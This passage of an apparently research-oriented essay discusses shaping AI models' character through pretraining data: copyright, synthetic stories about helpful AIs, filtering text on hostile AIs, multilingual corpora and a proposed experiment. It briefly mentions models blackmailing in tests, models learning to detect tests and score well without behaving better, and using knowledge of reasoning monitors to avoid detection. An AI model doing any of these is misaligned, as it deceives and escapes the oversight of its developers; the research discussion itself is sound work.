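Copyright does not always prevent training. Since 2019, Japanese law has allowed companies to use protected works for data analysis without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The European Union lets companies analyse works for commercial purposes unless the owners object.

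Upsampling could still create legal problems, because a model is more likely to reproduce a story word for word if it has seen the story many times. Publishing a translation normally requires the copyright owner's permission, so a company that translated novels for its own training might be unable to share the dataset with other researchers. New stories have an advantage here because anyone can write about a robot who looks after a child, even though copyright protects a particular robot cat and the way his author drew and wrote him.

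### Stories written to order

Aaron Silverbook reports in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that $5,000 in funding covered a small part of the cost of generating about a billion tokens. His *Silicon Morality Plays* introduces 5,000 novels, including the *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. Tice and colleagues tried novels of this kind with limited success.

Generating text is easy, but making it good takes extra steps. When Kutasov and colleagues produced their conversations about ethical dilemmas, Claude finished by comparing each answer with its constitution and rewriting it. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of the tests instead of about 1 percent. Stories may need just as much revision, but the researchers did not run the same comparison on them.

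Another problem is that a model may add things to a story that nobody asked for. A Hacker News discussion, *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who thought that many of the entries were subtle allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless AIs are and why people should give them more autonomy. Most of the judges had not noticed this while reading the semifinalists. Whether a story is an allegory depends partly on the reader, so this is one person's interpretation.

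However, *Story Imprinting* suggests such hints could affect a model. In one experiment, a human character gave good advice about spreadsheets and never complained, but the narration described body language suggesting dislike. The researchers had removed every story in which an AI judge found an openly stated preference. After training on 4,000 of these stories, the assistant was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks when offered an alternative. A developer who checked only what a fictional robot says and does might therefore miss some of what the model learns.

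Adding documents can also make a model slightly less capable. The finished models that Tice and colleagues trained with good examples averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model across seven standard tests, though some of the gap may be due to chance.

A developer could also demonstrate good character without stories. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents in a corpus. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the text so far in light of a set of written values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55 percent to the training data.

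The researchers trained some models with comments from the beginning of pretraining and others with the same comments only at the end. Only early comments improved the models' choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The advantage over late comments grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones in helping models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

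Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from documents they added late. The two teams used different kinds of text and tests, so it isn't clear which result would hold for stories about companions. Minder and colleagues also found that much of the benefit disappeared when the post-training conversations did not match the character in the comments. So adding stories about companions to the corpus may achieve little if post-training teaches a different personality.

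### Why the amounts of text are hard to compare

The table shows the closest experiment to each proposal.

| Change to the training text | Closest experiment | Text added | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| More text in another language | Llama 3.1 Swallow | 210 billion tokens | Knowledge about Japan |
| Repeating AI fiction from another language | None | n/a | n/a |
| Translating that fiction into English | Small models trained on general translations | Up to 1 gigabyte | How well models learn English |
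| New documents written to order | Tice and colleagues | 500 million tokens in midtraining | Choices in AI dilemmas |
| New stories written to order | Kutasov and colleagues | 14 million tokens | Blackmail and similar misbehaviour |

Swallow's additional Japanese text is 420 times as large as the set of documents that Tice and colleagues used in midtraining, and 15,000 times as large as Anthropic's set of stories. The experiments had different goals, so these ratios don't show that adding new stories is more efficient than adding Japanese text. Swallow's developers wanted a model that was good at Japanese, and nobody appears to have tested whether it is also less likely to blackmail people.

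Nearly every targeted document was about how an AI behaves, while most of Swallow's text was presumably about other things. If one token in a thousand came from a passage that portrays an AI, Swallow's extra training would have included 210 million tokens of such passages, 15 times as many as in Anthropic's stories. But those passages would include ordinary news and portrayals of AIs as rebels as well as companions, and few would explain why an AI made a difficult decision.

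Finally, the documents by Tice and colleagues resembled the tests more closely than Anthropic's stories did, and the models differed in size and later training. The comparison still supports the conclusion that a developer who only wants better AI characters should try targeted text before buying hundreds of billions of tokens in another language.

### The proposal to filter and generate

Some writers on AI safety go further and propose that developers remove much of the existing text about hostile AIs from training data, including some safety research, and add millions of stories, conversations and invented histories in which AIs help and protect people. They don't expect this alone to make a dangerous system safe, but they consider it an inexpensive addition to other precautions.

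In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples helped much more than filtering. The researchers suggest that a model trained without any text about AI risk may not know why deceiving its developers is wrong. They see a stronger case for filtering narrow technical material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use it to avoid detection.

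Filtering can also make a model less useful. People ask assistants about AI policy, and researchers use them to study how AI systems fail. A model that had never seen these subjects discussed would be less help with either. It might also falsely reassure a worried user, because its training text would describe only AIs that behave well.

A blocklist in one language would also change the balance between languages. If a developer with Llama 3.1's language mix removed 95 percent of the AI portrayals from its English text and none from its Japanese text, the Japanese share of the AI portrayals in those two languages would rise from 2 to 28 percent. Under the earlier assumptions about rebels in each language, the rebellious share would fall from 59 to 52 percent without any new Japanese text. If rebels were more common among the Japanese portrayals than among the English ones, the filter would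 raise the rebellious share instead.

Critics of generated stories worry that a more capable model might recognize that much of its training text was fabricated to influence it, and conclude that its makers can't be trusted. Fiction has plenty of characters who rebel after discovering that their world is fake, as in *The Matrix*. One answer is to label the stories as synthetic and explain their purpose.

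Some evidence suggests that labels would not spoil the effect. *Story Imprinting* cites Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that a source's credibility did not affect how much a model adopted the source's claims during fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have tested whether fabricated stories make a model distrust its developers, so the objection remains a guess about future models.

The stories may also not work in realistic situations. OpenAI saw little consistent difference between the effects of documents about good and bad AIs in its more realistic tests. The researchers also point out that such documents might make a model better at detecting tests, so that it would score well without behaving any better in actual use.

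### What companions would bring

Friendly robots in fiction are warm, patient and cooperative, which is useful in an assistant. But even a character who is an excellent companion in a story can be a poor model for an AI that millions of people use.

Doraemon encourages dependence, since Nobita asks him for help with almost every problem. But the gadgets often backfire, so a model could learn either that an AI should help a lazy boy avoid his homework or that doing so ends badly. A classifier that labelled Doraemon a companion would not distinguish between these two lessons.

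Other companions are loyal to one person in ways that harm everyone else. The robot boy Elektronik, for example, deceives teachers by taking his friend's place at school. An assistant that learned from him might lie to a user's employer or help a student cheat.

Obedience is not a reliable alternative to rebellion either. The autopilot in *WALL-E* and the computer in *The Wandering Earth* both turn on people while following orders. A developer who only rewarded a model for not rebelling could end up with a servile assistant that carries out harmful instructions. Few people would call an AI rebellious for politely refusing to help with fraud, even though it is disobeying its user.

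In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2017), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson discusses Innovation 25, a 2007 Japanese government plan that described a day in 2025 in the life of an invented family with a household robot. She argues that such visions use new technology to preserve a traditional family, in which women remain responsible for the home and have more children. She also connects official enthusiasm for robot carers with reluctance to admit foreign human carers. In an earlier article on what she called "robo-sexism", she argued that designers often gave humanoid robots a gender based on unquestioned stereotypes.

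Robertson writes mainly about real robots and government plans, so her work doesn't show that Japanese novels have more sexist robots than American ones. American fiction also has robot housekeepers and girlfriends. But plans like Innovation 25 are part of Japanese AI discourse, and a corpus with more Japanese text would contain more of them. Training on that corpus could make a model friendlier to users but also more likely to assume that a caring assistant is female.

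Stories written specifically for training could avoid some of these problems. The AI characters in these stories could be kind to everyone, refuse a friend's bad request and encourage people to manage without them. Kutasov and colleagues already included stories about keeping healthy boundaries. The characters should probably also resemble assistants, since the models in *Story Imprinting* learned more from characters that did.

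The same paper shows that incidental details can affect this resemblance. The researchers wrote about characters who were identical except that some came from famous universities, such as Yale and Cambridge, and others from less famous ones. The university played no part in the plot, but the assistant more often took on the habits or moral beliefs of the characters from famous universities. A companion's job, gender or nationality might likewise affect how much a model learns from it, so developers should vary such details deliberately.

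### An experiment that separates language from archetype

To test the multilingual proposal properly, researchers need to vary a corpus's language and its AI characters independently. They could start with two general corpora of equal size, one 90 percent English and 10 percent Japanese, the other split evenly between the two languages. They would remove most existing text about AI from both, using word lists written by native speakers of each language.

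Next they would add a fixed amount of new text about AI, in either English or Japanese. One version would portray AIs as rebels, another as companions, and a third as mere equipment. The third version matters because OpenAI found that documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs could both improve behaviour, and comparing only those two would miss this. Writers would write half of the stories in English and half in Japanese, then translate each into the other language, so that awkward translation affects both languages equally. The stories would also share settings and plots up to the point where the AI decides what to do.

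This design has twelve combinations of general corpus, language of the added text and type of character. Training a model from scratch for each would be expensive, but models with the same general corpus could share one pretraining run and receive the AI text in midtraining. At the prices Tice and colleagues paid, two shared runs would cost about $64,000. Doing each midtraining run three times would add about $115,000, for a total of roughly $180,000 before post-training. The repetitions are essential because differences between training runs could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the text.

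Adding the text only in midtraining might miss effects that need an early start, which Minder and colleagues found to be important. They let models process some documents without learning to predict them, which keeps the order of all the other data unchanged. The researchers could use the same technique to change when a model learns from the AI stories while keeping everything else the same.

All the models would then receive the same post-training, with equal numbers of English and Japanese conversations. The researchers would test every model in both languages before and after post-training. They should use dilemmas like those of Tice and colleagues, more realistic tasks, and tests for the faults of companions, including servility and gender stereotypes. They would again need comprehension questions to rule out misunderstandings.

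For each language of the stories and each language of the test, the main result would be

effect = misaligned choices after rebel stories − misaligned choices after companion stories.

If English stories changed English answers by 20 percentage points and Japanese stories changed them by 5, Japanese stories would have a quarter of the effect on an English-speaking assistant. Comparing the models with neutral AI text would show whether the general language mix changes behaviour even when the AI characters stay the same.

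These experiments would test how invented characters affect a model, but not whether real Japanese text contains better ones. To test that, the researchers could train two more models on the same language mixes, leaving the existing text about AI unchanged. If the half-Japanese model behaved better, that would directly support the multilingual proposal, and counting the AI characters in each corpus could help explain why. One run of each would cost about $70,000, though a single pair could differ by chance.

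Comparing existing models is much cheaper and could be a useful first step. Researchers could give the same dilemmas to Llama 3.1, LLM-jp-3.1 and Sarashina 2.2 in English and Japanese. A large difference would justify the full experiment, but it would not show that Japanese text had caused it, because the models also differ in size, source material and post-training, and the Japanese developers may have chosen safer sample answers. Finding no difference would be just as hard to interpret, because friendlier characters and weaker safety training could cancel each other out.

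The three Japanese models that started from Qwen 2.5 make a somewhat better comparison, since they share most of their original training. Their developers added 18, 20 and 70 billion tokens of Japanese. If misaligned choices fell steadily as the amount of Japanese rose, that would weakly support the proposal. But ELYZA and ABEJA started from a post-trained version and Bakeneko did not, and each team used its own data. With only three models, either difference could produce the same pattern.
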